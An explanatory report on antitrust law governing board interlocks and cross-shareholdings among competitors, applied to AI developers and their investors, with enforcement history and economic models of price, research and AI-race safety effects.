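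Akin Gump's *Recent FTC Merger Settlement Signals Increased Antitrust Agency Concerns About Coordination* sets out the objection that Congress has updated other antitrust laws to include non-corporate businesses but has not updated Section 8, and that no court had ruled on whether Section 8 covers them. Davis Polk's *FTC challenges director interlock involving non-corporate entity* called the FTC's position controversial.

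The distinction between corporations and limited liability companies matters less for AI than it did. OpenAI ran its business through a limited liability company until October 2025, but its main business is now a corporation, as is Anthropic. Google is a limited liability company, but outsiders join the board of its parent, Alphabet, which is a corporation. Whether Alphabet then counts as a competitor of Anthropic is also unsettled. Some courts have refused to treat a parent company as a competitor merely because its subsidiary is one, while a federal appeals court in California looked at how closely the parent controls the subsidiary. Alphabet controls Google closely, so it would probably count as a competitor under the second approach.

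### The FTC's wider power under Section 5

The FTC maintains that Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition", also covers interlocks outside the literal wording of Section 8 of the Clayton Act. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so neither the Justice Department nor a rival company can sue under it.

In their 2025 filing, the agencies defend this use of Section 5 by citing the law's history. The Supreme Court has held that Congress designed Section 5 to stop practices before they grow into violations of the older laws, and a Senate committee in 1914 named interlocking directorates among the practices it meant to stop. During the first Trump administration, two FTC commissioners had argued that an observer seat could violate Section 5 because it undermined the purpose of Section 8. Their choice of Section 5 suggests that they doubted whether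 Section 8 covered observers.

However, Congress chose the limits of Section 8 deliberately. If the FTC could use Section 5 against an interlock that falls under the 2% exception, the exception would not protect anyone from the FTC. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the filing as a whole but wrote that its Section 5 argument did not "necessarily correctly describe the law". He became the FTC's chairman later that month.

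The FTC first applied its broad 2022 policy on Section 5 in the 2023 settlement, according to Mondaq's *FTC Prohibits Interlocking Directorate and Enforces Standalone Violation of Section 5*. But a settlement creates no precedent, because the company agrees to it and no judge rules on the FTC's legal theory. Business groups want the policy replaced. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) that the policy's vague criteria raise compliance costs and discourage legitimate competition.

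### Section 7 and minority stakes

Section 7 applies to the purchase of all or any part of a company's stock, so a buyer can violate it without gaining control. It forbids a purchase whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". A court has to examine the market, the companies' positions in it and what the stake is likely to change, which Section 8 does not require.

Section 7 exempts a buyer who acquires shares solely for investment and does not use them "by voting or otherwise" to reduce competition substantially. A pension fund that buys shares in every large company easily meets these conditions, but a competitor would struggle to, especially if it also supplies the company and sells the company's products. Buyers must also notify the agencies before making large share purchases, with a similar exemption for passive investors. The FTC has long listed being a competitor among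 the signs that a buyer is not passive.

The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on a minority stake concerned the chemical company du Pont, which had bought 23% of General Motors around 1918 and sold it paint and fabric. In 1957 the Court found a violation, even though the government had waited some thirty years to sue. The Court considered the threat to competition at the time of the lawsuit. So a developer's stake in a company that was only a customer or research partner may become illegal after the two begin to compete.

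Non-voting stock removes the owner's most obvious means of influence and makes a claim to be a passive investor more believable. It is also exempt from the advance-notice rules, which apply only to voting shares, so the agencies may learn about a purchase from the news. But the owner still has a financial interest and keeps any power it has as a supplier or lender.

A federal appeals court considered such a case in 2005. Dairy Farmers of America, a milk cooperative, owned half of each of two competing dairies, and gave up its votes in one of them after the government sued. The lower court ruled for the cooperative. The appeals court reversed, holding that a stake can lessen competition even without control, and noted that the dairy's other owner depended on the cooperative for financing. Amazon and Google are in a similar position, since each supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns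 non-voting shares in it. But the cooperative's stakes were 50%, and a court might well see less danger in a stake of 13% or 15%. Miles and colleagues stress that nobody can win a case against passive owners without evidence of harm to competition.

### A worked example

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, have these accounts for their last fiscal year:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
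| Net worth | $3 billion | $400 million |
| Total sales | $2 billion | $150 million |
| Sales of competing coding assistants | $600 million | $90 million |
| Competing sales as a share of total sales | 30% | 60% |

If Ms Ortiz is a director of both Alder and Birch, she is breaking Section 8, because both companies exceed the size threshold and none of the sales exceptions applies. She must leave one board, even if she has never mentioned either company to the other. If Alder's coding assistant had earned only $30 million, or 1.5% of Alder's sales, she could keep both seats, even though Birch earns most of its money in that market.

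Now suppose Ms Ortiz leaves both boards, and two partners of the venture firm Heron take her seats. No individual is on both boards, so the case depends on deputization. The government would have a good argument if Heron's contracts entitle it to both seats and its partners discuss Alder and Birch together every Monday, but a poor one if the partners never discuss the companies and Heron lets them vote as they like.

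In the next case, Heron keeps its director at Alder but sends Mr Lund to Birch only as an observer. The government would have to persuade a court both that Heron serves through its representatives and that an observer can count as a director. No court has accepted both arguments together. The FTC could try Section 5 instead, and Section 1 would still apply if the two men helped the companies collude.

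Finally, suppose Heron withdraws, and Alder buys 14% of Birch in non-voting shares, with no seat and no information rights. Section 8 no longer applies. Suppose also that all coding assistants earn $1 billion in total, so that Alder has 60% of the market and Birch 9%. The government could probably stop a full merger under Section 7, since it would give one company 69%. To challenge the 14% stake, the government would have to show that Alder was likely to compete less hard because it shares in Birch's profits, or that Alder could influence Birch in some other way. That case is possible, but the government could easily lose it. The purchase would probably go ahead without review.

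### Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan

The European Union has no general ban on board interlocks. Its competition rules prohibit companies from colluding or exchanging sensitive information, whether or not they share a director, so Ms Ortiz's two seats would be lawful unless the companies did either. The EU's merger rules apply only when a buyer gains control, which Alder's 14% would not give it. A stake can still help to prove collusion. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that operated while one owned a minority stake in the other. Some member states have stricter rules. Italy bans interlocks between competing banks, insurers and other financial companies, and Germany can review some stakes below 25%.

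The United Kingdom does not ban interlocks either, although company law requires directors to avoid conflicts of interest unless the company approves them. Its merger rules reach further than the EU's, because the Competition and Markets Authority can review a purchase that gives the buyer "material influence" over a company's policy. Under its guidance, the authority may examine stakes of 15% or more, but smaller ones only in exceptional cases. Alder's non-voting 14% stake would probably escape review unless Alder also had a seat on Birch's board or Birch depended on Alder for computing power.

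Article 13 of Japan's Antimonopoly Act also bans interlocks, but unlike Section 8, it applies only where the shared post would substantially restrain competition in some market, so the authorities have to assess harm as they would for a merger. But it also covers ordinary employees of one company who become officers of another, which would include the head of research whom Section 8 leaves out.

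## How far has enforcement reached AI companies?

Enforcement has reached a few board seats at AI companies but none of the large shareholdings. Since 2022 the Justice Department and the FTC have pressed directors to leave the boards of competing companies. In 2026 the Justice Department was investigating a venture firm with partners on the boards of two companies that manage data for AI. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI while regulators were looking into it. But no authority has made Amazon, Google or Microsoft sell shares in Anthropic or OpenAI.

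### The revival of Section 8

Before 2022, the American government rarely challenged interlocks, and usually did so only while reviewing a merger, according to JD Supra. The best-known exception ended with Eric Schmidt leaving Apple's board in 2009. Arthur Levinson, a director of both Apple and Google, left Google's board the same year. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, began looking for interlocks between companies that had no plans to merge.

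On 19 October 2022 Jonathan Kanter's Antitrust Division at the Justice Department announced that seven directors had left five boards. *Directors Resign from the Boards of Five Companies* names the pairs of competitors, which included two makers of electronic components and two providers of online training. Nobody admitted breaking the law. Kanter called Section 8 of the Clayton Act "underenforced" and promised to review boards "across the entire economy".

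One of the five cases went beyond shared directors. The investment firm Thoma Bravo had three representatives on the board of the software company SolarWinds, one of whom also sat on the board of Dynatrace, another software company. All three left SolarWinds. If the department had objected only to the shared director, the other two could have stayed, so it was evidently relying on deputization. A month later, two other Thoma Bravo representatives left the board of a third software company, N-able.

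The N-able departures were among five resignations that the Justice Department announced in March 2023. Two others were by Sun Country Airlines directors affiliated with the investment firm Apollo, which was leading a bid for a competitor, the cargo carrier Atlas Air. In a separate case, a subsidiary of the investment firm Brookfield, which already owned one insurer, withdrew its nominee for the board of another.

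That August, two directors of the image-sharing site Pinterest left the board of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The Justice Department's *Two Pinterest Directors Resign from Nextdoor Board of Directors* reports a total of fifteen resignations from eleven boards by then. The figure seems to include Brookfield's nominee, who never joined the board.

One later case did involve a company that trains large AI models, though the dispute was about video games. In December 2024, the Chinese company Tencent removed its two directors from the board of the game developer Epic Games and gave up its right to appoint directors or observers on its own. It did not have to sell its shares.

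By January 2025 the Department of Justice and FTC had ended or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies. Miles and colleagues found roughly a hundred times as many companies sharing a director with a competitor. Some of those interlocks are probably lawful, but the agencies have clearly dealt with only a small fraction of the rest.

### The Quantum and EQT order

The FTC's main case of this period went much further than a resignation. On 16 August 2023 the FTC announced its first Section 8 case in 40 years, over natural gas in the Appalachian Basin. The private equity firm Quantum Energy Partners was selling a gas producer and a pipeline business to EQT, the country's largest gas producer, for $5.2 billion. As part of the price, Quantum would receive up to 55 million EQT shares and a seat on EQT's board. It would have become one of EQT's largest shareholders while still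 investing in competing gas production.

The FTC let the sale go ahead, but on these terms:

- Quantum may not take a seat on EQT's board. It needs the FTC's approval to join the board of any of the region's seven largest producers.
- Quantum must sell its EQT shares by a confidential date and may not buy more without approval.
- Until Quantum sells, a trustee votes its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders vote theirs.
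- The two companies must dissolve a joint venture that bought mineral rights.
- Both must run antitrust compliance programmes, and a monitor checks that they obey the order.

The FTC objected to the shareholding as well as the board seat. It alleged that a shareholder of that size could influence EQT's competitive decisions and see its confidential plans, and that this was an unfair method of competition under Section 5.

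The FTC's settlement with Quantum is probably the closest American precedent for an order against a cross-investment in AI, but a weak one. Because Quantum settled, no judge tested the FTC's reasoning. Quantum had also negotiated a board seat and would have had votes. Google has no board seat at Anthropic, and neither Google's nor Amazon's shares in the company carry votes, so a trustee would have no votes to cast. An order against either investor would have to rest on its financial interest, its access to information or its power as a supplier.

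### Enforcement under the second Trump administration

The campaign continued after the change of government in January 2025. On 15 September 2025 the FTC announced that three people had resigned from the board of Sevita Health. They had also been directors of Beacon Specialized Living Services. Both companies run homes for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The two companies had common private equity owners, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Continues Clayton Section 8 Enforcement Efforts on Interlocking Directorates* (2025). The FTC filed no complaint, according to Baker McKenzie's *US agency scrutiny of interlocking directors sparks board resignations*.

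Two weeks later the FTC voted 3–0 to deny Quantum's request to set aside the order against it. The commissioners found that Quantum had not shown any relevant change of fact and still had obligations to meet.

Daniel Guarnera, who ran the FTC's competition bureau, used the Sevita announcement to tell companies to check their boards whenever a private equity investor adds a director. But the case was easy because the same three people sat on both boards, so the FTC did not need deputization or any other disputed theory. It shows that the new leadership would enforce the plain wording of Section 8, but offers little evidence of how the FTC would treat an investment firm that sends different people to each company.

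### Musk v. OpenAI

Officials spoke about AI well before they were known to be investigating it. *The DOJ's A.I. Crackdown* (2024) reports that in April 2024 Andrew Forman, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, said AI competitors with shared directors were "something we're particularly focused on". However, a competitor brought the first interlock claim against an AI developer to reach a judge.

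Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, sued OpenAI in August 2024. In November he expanded the suit to 26 claims, with xAI as a fellow plaintiff and Microsoft among the new defendants. The interlock claims concerned two people:

- **Reid Hoffman** had been on Microsoft's board since 2017 and sat on OpenAI's until March 2023. The court dates the start of his OpenAI seat to March 2018, and the agencies' filing to March 2017.
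- **Deannah "Dee" Templeton**, a Microsoft vice president, was the company's non-voting observer at OpenAI from November 2023 to July 2024.

Each claim had a different weakness. Hoffman was a full director of both Microsoft and OpenAI, but OpenAI sold little before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he left its board four months later. The exceptions for small sales and the one-year grace period might well have protected him. Templeton served when the companies plainly competed, but she was only an observer. Unless Microsoft's board had chosen her as an officer, the plaintiffs would have had to argue that Microsoft itself was serving on OpenAI's board through her.

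Microsoft had given up the observer seat before Musk sued. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes this as voluntary, but notes that it happened after antitrust regulators had begun to investigate the arrangement. OpenAI said at the time that it would keep major partners and investors informed through regular meetings instead, so Microsoft probably kept access to some of the information it had received as an observer.

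OpenAI argued that the claims no longer mattered because Hoffman and Templeton had both left. The Department of Justice and FTC disagreed in January 2025, without taking a position on the facts. They relied on a 1981 appeals court decision about the engineering company TRW. In that case, a shared director had resigned from one board and sworn to avoid such posts in future, but the court still let the case continue. A defendant has to show that it is unlikely to break the same law again, even with a different director at a different company. The agencies added that an interlock can do harm after it ends, because a company may still hold a competitor's secrets.

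According to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*, the federal government's filing could make it harder for OpenAI to resist an injunction. The government also argued in the filing that observers can sometimes count as directors.

Both Republican commissioners at the FTC supported the filing, so the law firm Cadwalader described the position on observers as unanimous and expected it to survive the change of administration. But Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, objected to the Section 5 argument, partly because Musk had sued under a Californian law on unfair competition and Ferguson saw no reason for the FTC to tell a court how to read that law. He also began by welcoming the filing as a defence of Musk after what he called a "multi-year war" against him. It is therefore hard to know how much the support reflected a settled view of observers rather than sympathy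 for Musk.

On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for an injunction forbidding interlocks between Microsoft and OpenAI and stopping either company from benefiting from secrets already shared. The court later dismissed the Section 8 claim without deciding whether an observer can be a director. The surviving claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity. In January 2026 the judge let a jury consider whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its responsibilities to donors, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

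Her order did address shared investors. Musk and xAI claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors. They relied mainly on three newspaper articles, and xAI admitted that it could not produce a statement from any investor. The judge wrote that Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI did not by itself suggest that the two companies had agreed on anything. She also noted that xAI had raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

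OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, swore that the actual condition was narrower, and that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor. The judge did not decide whether this was true, but she accepted that such a rule could have a legitimate purpose.

### The Andreessen Horowitz investigation

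In August 2026, Sisco and Mascarenhas reported in *Andreessen Horowitz focus of DOJ probe over board directors* that the Justice Department had been investigating the venture firm for nearly a year. The firm creates an investor-level interlock between Databricks, where its co-founder Ben Horowitz is a director, and Fivetran, where another partner, Martin Casado, is a director. Both companies help businesses collect and analyse data, which many customers now use for AI.

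Databricks and Fivetran seem to have grown into competitors. Andreessen Horowitz first backed Databricks in 2013, and TechCrunch's *Why is the DOJ investigating Andreessen Horowitz’s board seats?* says the two companies were not necessarily direct competitors when the firm first invested. Fivetran's main business is software that copies data from a company's many systems into one place. Databricks later released Lakeflow, which does much the same, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *司法部调查a16z董事会利益冲突 AI数据赛道引关注* (2026). The two still cooperate in other areas, according to Axios' *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (2026).

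A merger may have drawn the department's attention to the firm's board seats. Casado was also on the board of dbt Labs, another data company, which Fivetran agreed to buy in October 2025. The department reviewed the deal for months and cleared it without conditions, and it closed in June 2026. The department opened its investigation into the board seats at about the same time as the merger review, and the investigation continued after the merger. Casado's seats on both boards may have been an interlock if Fivetran and dbt Labs competed enough, but the merger made that question irrelevant.

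Andreessen Horowitz could challenge the deputization theory, or argue that Horowitz and Casado do not act for the firm on the two boards. An information barrier between the two directors would make the second argument more credible. The firm could also rely on the sales exceptions. If Lakeflow brings in less than 2% of Databricks' revenue and no other Databricks product competes with Fivetran, the two seats would be lawful even if they count as an interlock.

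Axios suggests two reasons why the agencies had left venture capital alone until now: competition between young technology companies is hard to define, and many startups are too small for Section 8. Size is ceasing to be a reason in AI, where startups raise billions of dollars. Databricks itself raised money in August at a valuation of $190 billion.

The choice of target also surprised people because Andreessen Horowitz has close ties to the Trump administration, and its two founders each gave millions of dollars to a group that supported Trump in 2024. Axios infers that if the department is willing to investigate this firm, it is probably looking at others.

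When the story appeared, the department had not decided whether to act. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that the investigation existed. In mid-November, *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026) still described it as under way. The usual remedy would be for one of the two men to resign. In 2021, for example, Ari Emanuel, head of the entertainment company Endeavor, resigned from the board of the concert promoter Live Nation.

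Databricks and Fivetran compete in data software, so the case does not directly concern the market for large general-purpose models. But if a court accepted deputization in this case, Marc Andreessen's firm could not safely put any partner on the board of a Meta competitor while he sits on Meta's board.

### DoorDash and Instacart

A similar link exists between two delivery companies, DoorDash and Instacart. Alfred Lin, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, is a director of DoorDash, and Ravi Gupta, also a Sequoia partner, is the lead independent director of Instacart. DoorDash has agreed to buy Instacart for $17 billion. The companies discussed a merger in 2021 but stopped over antitrust concerns. The Justice Department will reportedly review the new deal, which the companies expect to complete in late 2027 or early 2028.

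Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the study by Miles and colleagues, told Garfinkle that interlocked directors may encourage competitors to merge, which ends the competition between them. He also said that such directors hesitate to hurt either company because they owe duties to both. That second point applies better to one person who sits on two boards than to Lin and Gupta, who each owe duties to one company but share Sequoia's interest.

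Section 8 may have little application after the merger, because DoorDash and Instacart will no longer be competitors once DoorDash owns Instacart, just as Fivetran and dbt Labs no longer are. Officials reviewing the merger can consider Sequoia's role, but they will mainly ask how the merger would affect prices and service.

Lemley's study seems to have influenced the department. His co-author Rory Van Loo said that the researchers first discussed their results with officials in 2025, and that one of them went through the analysis in more detail on a call in July 2026. The study found 4,632 investor-level interlocks. Fortune searched board disclosures and company filings and found more examples at the investment firms Sequoia, Iconiq and Bessemer. If the department applies its theory consistently, it will have many potential cases.

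### Merger reviews of the AI partnerships

The authorities that examined the shareholdings themselves had to use merger law, and most of them never reached the question of harm.

| Partnership | Authority | Review ended | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany | November 2023 | OpenAI did too little business in Germany in 2019 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission | June 2024 | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
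| Amazon and Anthropic | United Kingdom | September 2024 | Anthropic was too small in the UK |
| Google and Anthropic | United Kingdom | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | United Kingdom | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but not control |

The British review of Microsoft and OpenAI was the longest, at fifteen months. Under British law, gaining material influence over a company's policy counts as a merger, and moving from there to effective control counts as a new one. The Competition and Markets Authority thought Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but the deadline for reviewing that step had passed years earlier. The authority could act only if Microsoft had since gained control.

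The authority had reason to suspect that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because Microsoft had helped to bring Altman back within days of the board dismissing him in November 2023. But it concluded that Microsoft's influence, though strong, fell short of control. OpenAI had also become less dependent on Microsoft's computing power during the review. The authority warned that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

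The authority decided the two Anthropic reviews on different tests. In Amazon's case, Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million threshold, and the companies' combined market share was too small. In Google's case, it found that the investment and the cloud contracts did not give Google material influence over Anthropic's policy.

Both decisions describe Anthropic as it was in 2024. Anthropic would almost certainly meet the sales test today, even though the threshold has since risen to £100 million. Since January 2025 the authority has also been able to review some deals in which a large company invests in a small one, even if the latter has hardly any British sales. But the authority would still have to find material influence, which is difficult when the investor has no votes and no board seat. Anthropic's large computing contracts with both companies are the most likely source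 of such influence.

In the United States, the FTC has studied the AI partnerships but has not gone to court over any of them. China Daily (2025) reported in January that the FTC was also investigating Microsoft for possible anticompetitive conduct. A finding about how Microsoft sells its software would not necessarily affect Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

### The proposal to make Google sell its AI stakes

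The Justice Department came closest to breaking up one of these links in its search case against Google. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November the department asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included its stake in Anthropic. Since Google had already lost the case, the department did not have to prove under Section 7 that the stake reduced competition.

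Anthropic opposed the proposal, telling the court in February 2025 that forcing Google to sell its stake would lower Anthropic's value and make it harder to raise the money it needed to compete, including with Google. In March the department, by then under the Trump administration, dropped the proposal, so Mehta never had to decide whether to order a sale. The department said a ban on AI investments could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing field, and asked instead that Google give advance notice of future investments. Google has since invested billions more in Anthropic.

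Anthropic's argument was plausible, though it had an obvious interest in keeping a rich shareholder. An order to sell shares quickly can hurt the company that issued them, which in this case was the smaller competitor. The problem is less serious now that Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq. Google could sell gradually to many buyers, though selling such a large stake would still take a long time.

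### Why the largest stakes have gone unchallenged

Directors have less to lose than investors, which explains much of the difference in enforcement between board seats and shareholdings. A director who leaves a board loses a position and some pay, so most resign when the Justice Department objects. Google would have far more reason to defend its Anthropic shares in court. To win under Section 7, the government would also need evidence about prices, products and research in a market that changes within months.

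Amazon and Google built up non-voting stakes in Anthropic over several years. Merger reviewers usually assess whether a particular purchase gave the buyer control or influence, so an investor's financial interest can keep growing through purchases that each give it neither. American law allows agencies to challenge an investment long after the purchase, as the du Pont case showed, but no agency has brought such a challenge against an AI developer's shareholder.

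The quiet resignations have also left the law uncertain. When a director resigns, the government avoids a possible defeat, but no court decides whether deputization is valid or whether observers count. Investment firms can therefore keep advising their partners that an investor-level interlock is probably defensible. Andreessen Horowitz has the money and the legal arguments to fight, so its case could produce a ruling, but it could just as easily end with one resignation and no ruling.

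Public cases probably understate the effect of enforcement, since companies may avoid or end an interlock before anyone announces an investigation. Microsoft's departure from OpenAI's boardroom is a likely example, and Mike Krieger's resignation from Figma's board may be another. This caution applies to board seats, which companies can easily do without. Fear of the antitrust agencies does not seem to have discouraged investment, since Amazon, Google and Nvidia all added to their investments in Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026.

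## How does a stake in a rival change incentives?

A stake in a competitor softens competition, and simple arithmetic can estimate by how much. By the same arithmetic, the owner may have less reason to cut corners on safety to finish first. Standard economic models support both ideas, but a stake of about 13% has only a modest effect on prices. The effect on safety is less certain, because an investor may also supply money and computing power that speed up its rival.

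### The reason to raise prices

Suppose Alder owns a fraction *a* of Birch, with no vote and no board seat. Alder no longer does best by maximising its own profit alone. It does best by maximising:

Alder's own profit + *a* × Birch's profit

If Alder raises its price slightly, it earns more from the customers who stay and loses its margin (the price minus the cost of serving one more customer) on those who leave. Every company faces that trade-off. But some of the customers who leave go to Birch, and Alder owns a share of what Birch earns from them. For each customer it loses, Alder gets back:

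*a* × diversion × Birch's margin

Diversion is the fraction of Alder's lost customers who switch to Birch. This example assumes that Alder's stake in Birch is *a* = 0.134, the same as Google's share of Anthropic. It also assumes that both companies charge $100 a month, diversion is 20% and Birch's margin is 60%. If Alder loses five customers, one goes to Birch and brings it $60 of profit. Alder's share of that profit is $8.04, or $1.61 per lost customer, which is 1.6% of the price. If Alder owned all of Birch, as after a merger, it would get back $12 per lost customer, or 12% of the price.

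The stake affects Alder's pricing exactly as if each customer cost $1.61 more to serve. The actual price rise would be smaller, because companies rarely pass on all of a cost increase. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and Birch keeps its own price fixed, Alder would pass on half, or about 80 cents. The result also depends heavily on diversion. If half of Alder's lost customers went to Birch, the stake would have the same effect as a cost increase equal to 4% of the price.

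Birch owns none of Alder, so it has no share of Alder's profits to consider when setting its own price. It may still raise its price a little in response if Alder raises its own, because it then faces less competitive pressure. Google's stake in Anthropic therefore gives Google a reason to compete less hard against Claude, but gives Anthropic no direct reason to compete less hard against Gemini.

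This assumes that whoever sets Alder's price cares about the stake. A product manager whose bonus depends on Alder's own sales might ignore it.

### A modified index of concentration

Antitrust agencies often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. If Alder has 25% of a market and Birch has 30%, they contribute 625 and 900 points. If they merged, their combined 55% share would contribute 3,025 points, an increase of 1,500.

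Salop and O'Brien's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000) adapts merger analysis to partial stakes. Their modified index adds points for each company's interest in its rivals' profits. For a passive stake, it adds the stake times the two companies' market shares, so Alder's 13.4% stake in Birch adds 0.134 × 25 × 30, or about 100 points.

The stake adds much less than a merger because it changes only Alder's incentives, and Alder counts only 13.4% of Birch's profits. A merger makes each company take full account of the other's profits, which adds 750 points in each direction. The stake's 100 points are still not trivial, since the 2023 Merger Guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to the ordinary index in a highly concentrated market.

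The modified index comes from a model in which companies sell identical products, so it fits the AI market badly. If anyone can measure diversion, the pricing formula is a better guide, because two developers with large market shares may still sell to quite different customers.

Salop and O'Brien's framework also separates a financial interest from control, which can matter much more. Suppose Alder's 13.4% stake let it dictate Birch's decisions. If Birch gave up a dollar of profit so that Alder could earn one, Alder would lose 13 cents on its stake and gain a dollar. Alder would therefore want Birch to avoid competing with it almost everywhere. This could harm competition more than a full merger, because a merged owner would receive all of Birch's profits and have more reason to protect them. Non-voting shares help prevent this, unless the investor also has power as a supplier.

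### When an outside fund owns part of both

The same method can measure the effect of an outside fund, given an assumption about how much weight managers give the fund's interests. Suppose the venture firm Heron owns 20% of both Alder and Birch. Each company's founder owns 30% of that company and none of the other. Small investors with no say own the rest. Assume managers weigh the interests of Heron and the founder in proportion to their shares.

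A dollar of Alder's profit is worth 20 cents to Heron and 30 cents to Alder's founder. Weighting those amounts by 20% and 30% gives 4 + 9 = 13 cents. A dollar of Birch's profit is worth 20 cents to Heron and nothing to Alder's founder, so its weighted value is 4 cents. Alder's managers therefore count a dollar of Birch's profit as 4/13 of a dollar of their own, about 31 cents. Birch's managers value Alder's profit the same way.

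With the diversion and margin assumed earlier, the incentive to raise prices is now 3.7% of the price for both companies, and the modified index rises by about 460 points. Both effects disappear if managers ignore Heron, however large its stakes are.

Heron has such a large effect here because it has large stakes in both companies and influences both. *Unilateral Effects Screens for Partial Horizontal Acquisitions* (Brito, Osório and colleagues, 2015) found that a stake bought by an owner inside the industry harms competition more than an equal stake bought by an outside investor with holdings in several competitors.

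### Research and development

A stake also changes which research projects are worth doing. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) models companies that invest in research to lower their costs and whose discoveries partly spill over to rivals. "Overlapping ownership" covers both cross-investment and common ownership.

A company with an interest in its rivals' profits considers two effects that it would otherwise ignore. Its discovery lets it take sales from the rivals, which hurts them, but the part that spills over lowers their costs, which helps them. Which effect is larger depends on how much spills over. Unless demand has an unusual shape, more overlapping ownership has these results:

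| Spillovers | Research | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | Falls |
| Intermediate | Rises | Falls |
| High | Rises | Rises |

For example, suppose a research project would cost Alder $100 million, earn it $110 million, and take $90 million of profit from Birch. Alder would do it if it had no stake in Birch. With a 13.4% stake, it would lose $12 million on its shares, more than the $10 million it gains from the project. Suppose another project costs $112 million and also earns Alder $110 million, but Birch can copy it so easily that its own profit rises by $40 million. Without a stake, Alder would reject this project because it loses $2 million. With the stake, Alder gets $5.4 million back through its shares, so the project is profitable.

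López and Vives find that overlapping ownership can make society as a whole better off when spillovers are large enough, especially in industries with many companies. The case for it is much weaker if only consumers count, even in markets that are not very concentrated. When spillovers are intermediate, for instance, companies do more research but sell less, so customers pay more.

Spillovers probably differ between kinds of AI research. A developer can keep a new training technique secret for a while, but a method for making models safer is most useful to everyone if other developers adopt it too. If López and Vives's economic model applies to AI, a stake in a rival would discourage secret work on capabilities and encourage safety research that rivals can copy. This is only an inference, since López and Vives study research that cuts costs. A developer may also want to keep a safety method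 secret if it makes its products more reliable.

### A race to build the first AI

A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, which can be used to estimate the effect of a stake in a rival.

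In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

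Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. On the other hand, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

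*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more. A smaller gap between winning and losing therefore makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest narrowing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They do not discuss shares, but shares fit easily into the model. If a team cares only about money and owns a fraction *a* of its rival, the rival's success is worth *a* to it, so *e* falls from 1 to 1 − *a*. With two teams and *μ* = 1, the risks are:

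| Who owns what | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| No stakes | 50% |
| Alder owns 13.4% of Birch | 45.2% |
| Each owns 13.4% of the other | 42.3% |
| Each owns 25% of the other | 33.3% |
| Each owns 50% of the other | 0% |

When only Alder has a stake in its rival, Alder chooses a safety level of 0.56 and Birch chooses 0.54, compared with 0.50 for both when neither has a stake. Birch becomes more careful even though it owns no part of Alder, because Alder's caution makes Birch slightly more likely to win and so gives Birch more to lose from a disaster.

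The percentages are illustrative and depend on *μ*, which measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At *μ* = 2, both teams would choose full safety without any stakes. The percentages also depend on what the teams know. Mutual stakes of 13.4% lower the risk from 66.7% to 61.6% if both capabilities are public, but only to 64.3% if each team knows just its own.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that information generally makes the race more dangerous. In this example, the added risk comes from teams learning their own capabilities. Once teams know these, learning about the rival, as a link might allow, leaves the risk unchanged without stakes and slightly reduces it with them. At higher values of *μ*, learning about the rival can increase the risk.

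### Sharing the winner's gains by contract

Developers could also narrow the gap between winning and losing by promising in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the same race model. Under a windfall clause, every developer commits to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Winning then brings less, and losers benefit somewhat from the good causes the winner funds.

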